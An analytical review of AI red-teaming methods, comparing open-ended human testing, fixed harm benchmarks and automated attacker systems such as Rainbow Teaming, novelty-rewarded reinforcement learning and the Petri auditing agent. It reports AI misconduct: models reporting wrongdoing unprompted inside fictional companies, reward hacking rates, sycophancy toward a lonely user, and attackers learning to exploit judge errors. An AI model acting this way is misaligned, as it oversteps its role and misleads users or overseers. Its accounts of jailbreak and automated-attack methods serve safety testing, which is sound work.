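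These figures are useful for managing a project but hard to interpret as a measure of safety. Meta trained the model on what the testers found, so the testers had to keep finding new approaches to hold the rate steady. A fall in the rate could therefore mean either that the model had become safer or that the testers had run out of ideas. The rate also counts mild and severe violations equally.

Meta probably learned more from the testers' comments than it would have from a count of violations. The testers noticed that early versions of the model were more likely to give unsafe answers without noting any problem. Slightly later versions warned that the content was inappropriate but supplied it anyway, and the latest versions stopped doing this. A count would have recorded both failures without distinguishing them.

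### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each finding under five headings:

- the system, meaning the whole product and not just the model inside it
- the actor, or the person whom the tester is imitating
- the technique the tester used, with the steps needed to repeat it
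- the weakness that made it possible
- the impact, or the harm that could follow

The case of Marlow's widower fits this scheme. The system is Marlow with its memory, and the actor is a lonely man who isn't trying to make it fail. His technique is two weeks of ordinary conversation. The weakness might be a tendency to agree with the user, made worse by the complaints stored in Marlow's memory. The impact is that he stops calling his daughter.

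The scheme doesn't assume that the actor is hostile, so it also covers innocent users. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when an attacker does, yet most safety research assumes an attacker. Microsoft's testers have played several kinds of distressed user, including one who had lost a loved one. They were also working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for judging the model's replies.

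The paper recommends starting from an impact and working backwards to the ways someone might cause it. This keeps testers from spending weeks on clever tricks with no consequences. But it also limits free exploration, because a team can only start from impacts it has already thought of.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft use software to send prompts and score replies in bulk, but they don't want it to replace people. They found that a model can reliably judge simple things, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but is less reliable on medicine or cybersecurity, where they have had to ask specialists. They also want testers who know the culture in question and who can ask themselves, "do these outputs make me feel uncomfortable?"

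The team's evidence on languages is mixed. They tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that refusals carried over to the other languages surprisingly well, even though Microsoft had done the later stages of training, including safety training, only in English. The team didn't assume that this would hold for languages with much less training text, or that testers could simply translate an English idea of harm.

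All of this is testimony from experienced practitioners, who offer five case studies but do not compare what people and software found in the same time. It is good evidence that people find problems worth fixing, but it is harder to say whether software would have missed them.

### Asking outsiders to look

In July 2026, Microsoft announced an External Red Team Alliance in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. The company argued that finding many of the most serious failures takes specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge, and that no single company's staff has all of it. Microsoft funded 18 university labs on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join its tests directly.

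The gifts are unrestricted, so the labs don't have to test Microsoft's products or deliver anything. They are also small. Pistorius (2026) reports that the University of Washington received $25,000, and NYU (2026) announced the same amount for its group. If every lab got that much, the total would be $450,000. The alliance shows that Microsoft takes outside knowledge seriously, but it is too new to have produced evidence that the approach works.

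OpenAI had tried a public contest a year earlier. On 5 August 2025 it released two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and offered ten prizes of $50,000 each for previously unreported flaws in the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b. The company hoped for "thousands of independent minds attacking from novel angles" (quoted in Weedon, 2025, *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*). The rules, set out in *Red-Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025), allowed each team to submit up to five findings and use any method that didn't retrain or alter the model. Judges scored each finding from 0 to 10 on severity, breadth, novelty, reproducibility and the quality of the method.

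The competition page lists 5,555 entrants but only 207 submissions. *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), from the Munich research centre MCML, gives higher figures, with over 5,900 participants and more than 600 in the ranking. MCML's team finished in the top 20 with a study of ways round safeguards that rely on the model's own reasoning. The study is useful, but it is closer to a stress test than to the discovery of a new harm.

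The contest was also not fully open. It suggested nine topics, including deception, sabotage and models that behave differently when they notice a test. A report like the one on Marlow's widower would probably have scored badly on novelty, because people had already worried about emotional dependence on chatbots. Weedon, a former head of red teaming at the games company Niantic, objected that the contest gave little emphasis to known problems such as child sexual abuse material and harmful attachments to chatbots. She also pointed out that it was unclear which flaws counted as already known.

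The contest also came too late to affect the decision to release the models. OpenAI opened the contest on the day it released them and can't recall a model that people have downloaded. The entrants' findings could still improve later models and defences.

### Where people look when they can choose

Free exploration works only if people spread out across subjects. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested whether they do in the paper *STAR*. They took conversations from Anthropic's crowdworkers and from a large public event at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023. They added some from their own exercise, also called STAR, in which each tester got a specific assignment, and some real conversations that users had flagged because a Google DeepMind model behaved badly. They then sorted all the conversations into 20 clusters by subject. The percentages below come from their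 counts for six of the clusters.

| Subject of conversation | Anthropic crowd | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| Refusals and AI training | 3% | 18% | 1% | 11% |
| Personal and financial data | 3% | 13% | under 1% | 1% |
| Gender and race bias | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | under 1% | 1% | 30% |
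| Software and image analysis | under 1% | under 1% | 0% | 13% |

Anthropic's workers and the DEF CON participants both had fairly open instructions, but the workers asked for help with wrongdoing, while the participants sought personal data and asked how the models were trained. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open instructions didn't give broader coverage than their own detailed ones. They suggest that testers tend to look for familiar or easily exploited flaws, and that rewards for easily identified harms make this worse.

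Neither group spent much time on advice and recommendations, the subject users complained about most. It accounted for nearly a third of the flagged conversations but about one in 200 of the crowdworkers' attacks. The detailed assignments in STAR didn't solve this problem, because they missed these complaints too.

The comparison is limited because the exercises used different models in different years, and the clustering may partly reflect each model's writing style. Users also flag answers that are merely useless, which a red team could reasonably ignore. But a gap this large is hard to attribute to these factors alone, and it matters most for cases like the widower's, which would look like a request for advice about his family.

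#### How much the instructions matter

The wording of a brief affects the results, even when the brief is open. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions, including Anthropic's from 2022, to name a harm broadly, more narrowly or very specifically. They gave the 45 resulting versions to an AI attacker and ran 22,500 attacks on five models.

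Broad instructions succeeded 18.3% of the time, the middle level 16.1% and the most specific 17.3%. Leaving the target vague didn't reduce success, which mildly supports the case for free exploration. The pattern varied by subject, though. The most specific instructions did best for psychological harm, at 22.7%.

Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included example attacks (21.7% against 14.4%) and less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1% against 18.7%). The researchers didn't vary these features separately, so other differences between the five originals may explain the results. More importantly, the attackers weren't people, and a success rate doesn't measure how many kinds of harm an attacker found. Feffer and colleagues argue that coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery". For example, one added line in the instructions might have led the crowdworkers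 who never asked for code to do so.

### Who attacks and who judges

Results also depend on who does the testing. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* names misgendering, cultural erasure and coded hate speech as harms that people know from experience but that formal tests rarely include. A team that has never encountered these harms may not think to look for them.

STAR partly tests whether direct experience of a harm helps people find it. When testers tried to get hateful or stereotyped content about a particular group, members of that group were no more successful than outsiders. But annotators from the targeted group said the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for outsiders. On stereotypes the gap was three points, too small to be reliable. STAR told its testers which group to target, so it couldn't show whether people with direct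 experience would have picked better targets themselves.

Judgments of whether an attack succeeded haven't become much more consistent since Ganguli and colleagues measured disagreement in 2022. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. In a test for the same paper, eight automatic graders marked the same 1,040 replies, and the share counted as successful attacks ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One grader rated the older of two models as more vulnerable, while another gave the opposite result.

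The graders agreed on the vast majority of replies because most were obviously harmless. They disagreed on 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that a human annotator marked as successful attacks. The count of successful attacks isn't definitive because it comes from one annotator, but the disagreement was concentrated in the cases a red team is looking for. People who find a new and subtle attack should therefore expect disagreement about whether it counts as a success.

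### What supporters reply

Supporters accept much of this criticism. Ganguli and colleagues suggested combining free exploration with a list of harms, and Bullwinkel and colleagues treat red teaming and benchmarks as complementary. The criticism also doesn't refute the view that two teams find different things, and a second team would have nothing to add if one search could find everything.

The overlap between two teams' findings can help estimate how many problems both have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 distinct problems with Marlow and another, working separately, finds 15, with three problems on both lists. The second team found 3 of the first team's 20, or 15%. If it also found 15% of all problems, there are about 100 in total, of which the two teams have found 32. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. The method assumes that every problem is equally easy to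 find. If both teams concentrate on the same familiar topics, their findings will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

The main reply is to recruit more widely. IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, ran a red teaming exercise across Asia in late 2024 because no single party could test so many languages and cultures. Campaign Asia reports that 54 experts in linguistics, sociology and cultural studies from nine countries tested four models in person, and that more than 300 people joined online. A single prompt was enough to elicit the bias in 86.1% of the cases they found.

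That last figure can support either side. It doesn't take a skilled attacker to find bias that appears after one prompt, and a company could easily put such prompts into a fixed test. But the company would still need somebody who knew the local stereotypes to write the prompts and recognise a bad answer.

The exercise ran again in 2026 with more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). This time they looked for leaks of private data in AI apps. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* reports that the apps' defences were weaker in regional languages than in English, which suggests Microsoft was right not to generalise from Chinese, Spanish and Dutch.

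Both Singapore exercises recruited a wider range of testers, but the organisers still chose the subject, which was bias in one and data leaks in the other. Recruiting a Tamil speaker or a nurse makes it more likely that someone will recognise an unfamiliar problem, provided that the brief allows time to follow it up and the report form has a place to record it.

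## The case for fixed harm areas and repeatable tests

When a tester records an unfamiliar problem, the company has to decide what to do about it. People who favour fixed tests argue that it can't base that decision on a finding nobody can repeat or compare. If one tester reports that Marlow was rude about somebody's daughter, the company can't tell whether last year's version was better or a rival's assistant is worse. They therefore think testers should work from a published list of harms and give every model the same tests.

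Reusing the same scenarios also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose Marlow's next version fails 6 of 300 fraud scenarios, down from 12. If the company wrote 300 new scenarios, the drop could easily be luck, because two equally safe versions would show a gap that large about 15% of the time. If the company reused the old scenarios and saw six failures fixed and no new ones, luck would be a less plausible explanation, because all six changes would go in the same direction by chance only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5^6).

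MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, launched a safety benchmark called AILuminate in December 2024. Its president, Peter Mattson, said that companies had "no standardized way of evaluating product safety" and that AI needed standard tests as cars and planes do, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). The comparison is limited because attackers, unlike the wall in a crash test, search for weaknesses.

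*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and researchers had used only 12 on the leading models by March 2024. Developers had no obligation to run the same tests, and outside testing didn't always help buyers either. The UK's AI Safety Institute, for example, had published results for five models without naming them.

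### Where lists of harms come from

Many developers start with their own usage policy, the rules on what customers may do with a model. This is convenient because the company has already decided what it wants to prevent. But each company writes its own policy, so two companies' scores for "fraud" may cover different conduct. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) also reports the criticism that in-house testing favours the developer's categories over those users might come up with.

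Law is another source. According to the AI Alliance's *MLCommons Taxonomy of Hazards*, the MLCommons list concentrates on conduct that most countries forbid because it seriously endangers individuals or society. Choosing harms this way doesn't depend on any one company's preferences, but it works less well for harmful things that are legal, such as Marlow agreeing that the widower needn't call his daughter.

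Governments also publish lists of AI risks. NIST, the US standards agency, catalogues generative AI risks in AI 600-1, and the EU's Code of Practice lists systemic risks.

An industry standard such as AILuminate has to turn its list of hazards into a test that people can run. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* combines the hazard categories with rules for deciding whether a reply is a violation and with imagined users who might write dangerous prompts. Specialised AI models apply the rules to the replies. The safety test is available in English, French and Chinese, and for each language MLCommons has 12,000 public practice prompts and another 12,000 that it keeps private for the official test.

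### Three current lists

AILuminate has twelve categories. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, worked with NVIDIA and Microsoft on a newer taxonomy for businesses. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) divides it into five broad areas and gives examples within each. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes models' results on its tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which sorts the tests into nine risk areas. The table shows where some harms fall in each list. "Not named" means only that the harm isn't among Artificial Analysis' examples.

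| Harm | AILuminate | Artificial Analysis taxonomy | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | Own category | Under content | No area of its own |
| Self-harm | Own category | Under content | No area of its own |
| Chemical and biological weapons | One category for indiscriminate weapons | Under content | Two separate areas |
| Violent extremism | Under violent crimes | Not named | No area of its own |
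| Fraud | Under non-violent crimes | Not named | No area of its own |
| Cyberattack | Under non-violent crimes | Under cybersecurity | Under security |
| Telling users what they want to hear | No category | Under human-AI interaction | Under human-AI interaction |
| Loss of control over an AI system | No category | Not named | Own area |

These choices affect what a reader can learn from the scores. In the MLCommons list, terrorism shares a category with murder, assault and domestic abuse. Suppose a test had 1,000 prompts about violent crime, 50 of them about terrorism, and a model failed half of those 50 but nothing else. Its violation rate for the category would be 2.5%, which looks quite good. Kaiyom and colleagues used only six categories in 2024 but gave fraud its own, so a weakness there would have been easier to spot.

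The widower's case would fit best in the row on sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. AILuminate has no category for sycophancy, but the newer lists do, perhaps because many more people now confide in chatbots.

Gray Swan's five areas of general risk are almost the same as the five in the Artificial Analysis taxonomy, but this is not independent agreement, because Gray Swan is one of the taxonomy's supporting partners. Scale, which also sells testing, is another. Most of the other partners are technology companies too, which is reasonable for a list aimed at businesses but may explain why it starts with companies' concerns.

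### From public competition to private benchmark

Gray Swan gets many of the attacks for its fixed tests from the public. Since September 2024 it has held 19 competitions in which people attack models without knowing which ones they are. It has paid more than $1 million in prizes. Entrants contribute jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page).

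The latest competition, Hazard Hunt, ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. Its 4,508 entrants sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks (2.8% of attempts), in which the model did something it should have refused to do. Break rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model from NVIDIA.

Only 1,179 people broke any model, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Many of these breaks were probably small variations on a trick that had already worked. The rates also depend on which models the best attackers happened to target, so nobody could repeat the competition next year and treat a difference in the rates as progress.

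Gray Swan's researchers write benchmarks and run each new model release on them. They keep the test items private to keep them out of training data. The benchmarks for chemical and biological weapons use both single messages and longer conversations, and their published measure is the "chance of a break within one attempt", the probability that one attack gets help the safeguards should have blocked. Gray Swan has measured 54 models this way.

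The table gives results for three models that Gray Swan reported on in November 2026. Its last column shows how often each model cheated on ordinary tasks, a different problem known as reward hacking.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Cheating on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

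These figures let a reader compare two developers on the same tests. But the chance of a break per attempt is easy to misread, because real attackers don't stop after one. If every attempt were independent, someone trying to get help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra would have about an even chance of at least one break in 50 attempts (1 − 0.986^50 ≈ 0.51). Reaching the same odds with Gemini 4 Neon would take about 12 attempts. In practice attempts aren't independent, so an attacker who learns from each refusal should do better than this, and one who keeps sending slight variations of a failed attack should do worse.

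Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in the results. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", so the company ranks developers that are, or could become, its customers. Gray Swan has published an independence policy, but the conflict of interest is harder to dismiss because outsiders can't inspect the private test items.

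### Agreeing on the rules first

Even with a list of harms, graders can disagree about what counts as a failure, as Wan and colleagues found. Scale addresses this by writing the scoring rules before testing starts. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the company does this for cyberattacks, where defenders and criminals often make the same requests.

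Scale's graders score the user's request before reading the reply, because a harmless reply makes the request look innocent and a dangerous one makes it look malicious. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who gets a working program only has to find a target, while one who gets an explanation also has to write the program.

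The two scores together determine how serious a finding is. A working tool that scans for weaknesses is a medium-level finding if the user wanted to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a victim. To catch over-refusal, Scale writes requests on one topic in four ways and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk increases.

Scale's second score, "capability uplift", isn't quite uplift in the sense used in threat models, because it doesn't subtract what the user could have got elsewhere. Oathout and colleagues themselves point out that attackers can turn to a more permissive model.

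In September 2026, Scale tested six models on 1,849 human-written prompts. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another AI model marked a reply as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which was open-weight, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed model stayed under 16%, and the best two were under 1%.

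The difference between 44% and 1% is too large to come from marking rules alone. The results are much less useful for choosing between the best two closed models, because a stricter grader could reverse their order. All the prompts were also single messages, although Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as coding agents, which write and run programs over many steps. Scale's article explains well why scoring rules matter, but Scale, like Gray Swan, has a commercial interest, and the article also advertises its services to developers, businesses and governments.

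### What should the number measure?

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, combines five evaluations into one score. Four are based on public tests. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth to test whether models still refuse harmful requests when common attack techniques are used. A model scores higher for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones about the same kind of harm, but refusals count for more.

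The index covers much less than the taxonomy behind it. Artificial Analysis restricted the first version to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use: offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety and mass-casualty weapons. It leaves out bias and manipulation for now because the right response is a matter of judgement, and privacy because it depends so much on context. This narrow scope makes the score easier to defend, but Marlow could rank first without anyone checking how it treats lonely people.

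Test conditions also affect results. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services but runs open-weight models itself, without a separate safety filter. An attacker who downloaded an open-weight model would do the same, so the test fairly measures what attackers can get. It is a less accurate guide for a bank that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filter.

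FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested four models under identical conditions to find out how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while jailbreaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. All four models date from July or earlier. Unlike the chance of success per attempt, the cost takes an attacker's persistence into account, and a manager with no background in statistics can understand it.

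In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a way to compare individual jailbreaks. It would grade them by how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*). The proposal is based on CVSS, the scale that computer security already uses to rate software flaws.

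Perhaps the best argument for fixed tests is that testers can rerun them after a model is released. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, has a set of 542 prompts that range from harmless biology to topics it thinks developers should restrict. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports regular runs of these prompts on models from ten developers. Between early October and early November, most scores barely changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. A system card published at launch could not have included that change, and a new round of open-ended red teaming would probably have missed it.

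### What a list leaves out

Critics object that a list can't include a harm nobody has thought of, and that developers learn to pass tests they know about. Keeping the prompts private only partly solves the second problem, because anyone who tests a closed model has to send the prompts to the developer's servers, where the developer could in principle read them. Even if the developer never reads them, it knows the published categories. If every leaderboard covers chemical weapons and none covers romance scams, the developer knows that extra work on chemical weapons is the way to improve its ranking.

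Artificial Analysis has already had to respond to this in a separate index for AI models that make decisions. In November 2026, it raised the share of that index based on private data from 25% to 45%, partly to guard against gaming (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It also dropped WildGuardTest, a public safety test, because scores were too high to distinguish between models.

A 2024 US exercise gives some evidence on how well an official list works. It began with an online qualifier, run with NIST and open to any adult US resident. According to Kennedy and colleagues, 457 people enrolled and attacked three models, trying, for example, to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public AI testing, then chose participants from the 30 highest scorers for an in-person event that October at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in security.

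The testers at CAMLIS tried to make each system produce violations in six risk categories taken from AI 600-1, a NIST catalogue. Unlike testers in most exercises, they also assessed whether the catalogue itself was useful for this kind of work.

The organisers' report was never published, as a participant confirmed in *unofficial publication* (2025), a post on a Williams College website. Wired described the findings in August 2025, and The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises Wired's story. The targets included Meta's Llama model and an avatar generator from the company Synthesia, and the testers found 139 new ways to bypass the systems' safeguards. Llama gave out information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance on cyberattacks.

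The testers reportedly found some of NIST's categories too vaguely defined to be useful, but neither The Decoder nor Kennedy and colleagues identify which ones. One of the harms under test, unhealthy emotional bonds between people and AI tools, illustrates how the problem could arise. The widower's case would have fit this category, but a tester would still have had to decide at what point his evening chats became unhealthy. Two testers using the same list could easily disagree, and their results would then not be comparable.

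The exercise complicates the case for both fixed and open-ended testing. People working from a list of six categories still found 139 ways past the safeguards, so a fixed list leaves room for discovery. But these were mostly new routes to harms that NIST had already named. Without the report, outsiders can't check how the testers counted to 139 or run the same attacks on a newer Llama.

### Revising the list

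Supporters of fixed tests reply that lists of harms can change. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Mattson 2024) describes a first version with 13 hazard categories, only seven of which had any tests. It covered only an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant. Version 1.0 had 12 categories and tested all of them, and MLCommons has since added languages, pictures and jailbreaks. Exploration can also help developers of fixed tests expand them. Kennedy and colleagues write that the first Singapore exercise, which looked for cultural bias, provided data for building new benchmarks.

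Each revision of the tests makes it harder to compare old results with new ones. If Marlow's makers add 50 scenarios about emotional dependence and the violation rate rises from 4% to 7%, the assistant itself may not have changed. They could run both the old and new tests on the same version of Marlow and report both scores. This takes more work, but it keeps the earlier results useful.

Revision can also drop harms from the list. The Trump administration's AI action plan of July 2025 called for much the same kind of testing as the CAMLIS exercise. According to The Decoder, it also ordered NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" and "climate change" from its framework. A tester working from the revised list may report no misinformation only because nobody asked them to look for it.

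## The case for letting AI systems explore

Recruiting more testers and extending lists of harms take time, and supporters of automated red teaming think people will never have enough of it. Anthropic alone released new models in July, September, October and November 2026. Marlow's fifteen testers could hold at most 210 evening conversations in two weeks, while an AI tester could hold thousands of long ones with each new version, in every harm area. When Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI model tests another, in October 2025, it argued that the range of possible behaviours "far exceeds what researchers can manually test".

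### Attacker, target and judge

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, a 2022 DeepMind paper by Perez, Huang and colleagues, set out the loop that most automated systems use. An attacker model writes a message, the target model replies, and a judge model classifies the reply as harmful or harmless. The target in the paper was a chatbot built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher was also the attacker, and its only instruction was to continue a list of questions to ask someone. It produced 500,000 questions, and the judge marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive, although no one had suggested a topic.

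They then used reinforcement learning to reward the attacker whenever a reply was offensive. The share of offensive replies rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible". Asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible often produced an offensive reply, so the training reinforced that question.

An attacker rewarded only for success is likely to settle on one kind of question. If one question works 40% of the time and the attacker's other ideas work 4% of the time, trying something else usually earns less reward, and training gradually removes the other ideas. The attacker then keeps asking similar questions, such as ones about invisibility, and the developer learns almost nothing from the repeats. Perez and colleagues limited this narrowing with a penalty for drifting too far from the attacker's original way of writing, but a stronger penalty also meant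 fewer successes.

### Keeping one attack in every cell

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, avoided this repetition with an archive. Theirs was a grid of ten harm areas by ten styles of attack, such as role play, and each cell held the most effective prompt found so far for that combination. Each round had four steps:

1. The software picked a stored prompt at random and a different cell to improve, favouring cells with weak attacks.
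2. A model rewrote the prompt for the new harm area and then for the new style. The software discarded the result if it was too close to the original wording.
3. The target answered the new prompt.
4. A judge compared this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell, and the prompt that drew the more unsafe answer kept the place.

An excellent attack in the cell for fraud and role play can't displace a mediocre one in the cell for self-harm and slang, because the search only compares attacks within the same cell. But the excellent attack can still be rewritten to fit the other cell. When the researchers stopped reusing stored prompts, or only allowed rewrites within the same cell, the search found fewer working attacks.

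After 2,000 rounds against two small Llama models from Meta, about 92% of the stored prompts drew an unsafe reply. This means that about 92 of the 100 cells held a working attack after an average of 20 attempts per cell, not that 92% of all attempts worked.

### Rewarding novelty

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI kept reinforcement learning but changed the reward. A language model first writes a long list of goals, each with a yes-or-no question to check whether the goal was met. For Marlow, one goal might be to get a letter impersonating a bank, with the question "Does this text impersonate a bank?" The model can invent goals from a few examples or extract them from records of earlier attacks by people.

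The attacker then makes several attempts at each goal and sees its earlier attempts every time. Its reward has four parts:

reward = success × closeness to an example × novelty × brevity

In the tests for unsafe replies, the success score averaged two grades, one from a question specific to the goal and one from OpenAI's general moderation tool. The term for closeness to an example attack applies only to the first attempt and keeps the attacker near its assigned goal, while the novelty term applies only to later attempts. The brevity term discourages the attacker from adding random text, which can make any message look new.

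An attempt's novelty is 1 minus its similarity to the most similar earlier attempt. To measure similarity, the software turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then removes the part that reflects the goal. The rest mostly represents style, so using the same trick to ask about a different crime gets a low novelty score.

Suppose the attacker has already got the bank letter from Marlow by claiming it was for a play. The table gives invented scores for three possible next attempts of equal length.

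| Next attempt | Success | Highest similarity to an earlier attempt | Novelty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same play with new names | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| A staff training exercise | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.300 |
| An unrelated riddle | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

If only success counted, the play would score highest. Because the software multiplies success by novelty, the training exercise ranks first, although it works less well. If the software added the two instead, the useless riddle would score 0.92, almost as much as the play's 0.95.

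Beutel and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo. An attacker rewarded only for success succeeded 96% of the time, but its attacks were nearly identical, with a diversity score of 0.02. The full method succeeded 79% of the time and scored 0.14. An untrained model that followed an example scored 0.24 for diversity but succeeded only 1% of the time.

The success rates come from the general moderation tool. When judged by the questions specific to each goal, the attackers trained over several attempts succeeded only 3% of the time. They had mostly learned to get some kind of unsafe reply, whatever the goal was, so the harms they produced were much less varied than the list of goals.

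A newer remedy is to train the attacker against varied targets. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI attacker trained with about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent flagship model. The attacker and its targets train together, so an attack stops earning reward once the targets learn to resist it. With only one target, early versions often settled on a narrow class of attacks, much as Gopher had. Training against many targets with different weaknesses made this less common, because no single attack worked on all of them.

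### Auditing agents

Petri tests a target model over many turns, with less emphasis on winning any single exchange. A researcher gives it a seed instruction, a short description of what to investigate. An auditor model then plans a scenario and plays the user. The auditor can also invent tools for the target, make up their results, and roll the conversation back to try another approach. A judge scores each finished transcript for qualities such as deception and sycophancy, so that people can read the most worrying transcripts first.

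Petri's first release came with results for 14 models and 111 seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 seeds. Two auditors each ran every seed on every target, and three judges scored the 362 transcripts per target, giving 1,086 scores for each. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It later handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that others would see the results as neutral.

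In some scenarios, models working inside fictional companies found evidence of wrongdoing and tried to report it without being asked. The researchers then varied the details and found that models sometimes did this even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Testing this by hand would have required writing new fake emails and documents for each variation.

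Other recent systems adapt during the search. The one in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) first tries a single message and starts a conversation only if that fails to produce a harmful reply. The attacker then sees the risk category, the conversation so far and the judge's feedback. *EvoFlint* (2026) extends the archive idea to strategies for whole conversations. Its mean success rate across four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, was 72.1%, compared with 44.0% for the best rival system. By the fifth generation, its archive held 39 named strategies, sorted so that a developer could tell which harm areas were most exposed.

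*CART* (2026) describes a system that uses each result to decide where to test next. It returns to risk categories that have produced failures but keeps sampling those whose failure rates are still uncertain. It found a higher failure rate than a fixed set of prompts on every target where the researchers could compare the two. The system is therefore better at finding failures, but its failure rate doesn't estimate what ordinary users would encounter, because it tests more heavily where the model is weak.

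### Who decides where to look?

People choose the grid before the search begins, even though Samvelyan and colleagues call their method open-ended. The software can fill every cell in that grid, but it cannot add new rows. Researchers also tend to reuse each other's grids. *Rainbow Teaming* expanded the harm categories of Llama Guard, a safety filter from Meta, and *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) reused Llama Guard's categories with styles adapted from *Rainbow Teaming*. If the original list omits a harm, several systems that look independent can therefore omit it too.

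The method in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups attacks by the similarity of their text instead of using a grid, so the search isn't limited to a fixed list of styles. This doesn't guarantee new harms, because two prompts with no wording in common may both be attempts to get help with the same fraud.

Petri's auditor has more freedom, but people still write the seeds, and Anthropic reports that most of the work of writing them goes into brainstorming possible behaviours. Each seed in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) is an instruction to invent a new scenario that brings out a named failure. This should be good for finding new routes to a known harm, but the auditor would find a new risk domain only by accident.

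Such accidents are possible if the judge checks for harms beyond the one in the seed. Suppose a seed about privacy leads the auditor to play a widower talking to Marlow. The auditor could start with a memory already full of complaints about his daughter, which would save two weeks of conversation. Petri's judge might then give Marlow a bad score for sycophancy, although nobody had asked about loneliness. In the first experiment by Perez and colleagues, the attacker had almost complete freedom, but the judge recognised only offensive language, so it would have passed the same conversation.

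### How often the judge is wrong

In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), one attack prompt to a Llama 2 model was a question about how to tell whether a cat was a good friend. The model's response was a polite but false claim that cats can't be friends with humans because they aren't sentient. The judge gave this response a 0.99 probability of being toxic. Rewarding an attacker for such responses trains it to find the judge's mistakes rather than the target's.

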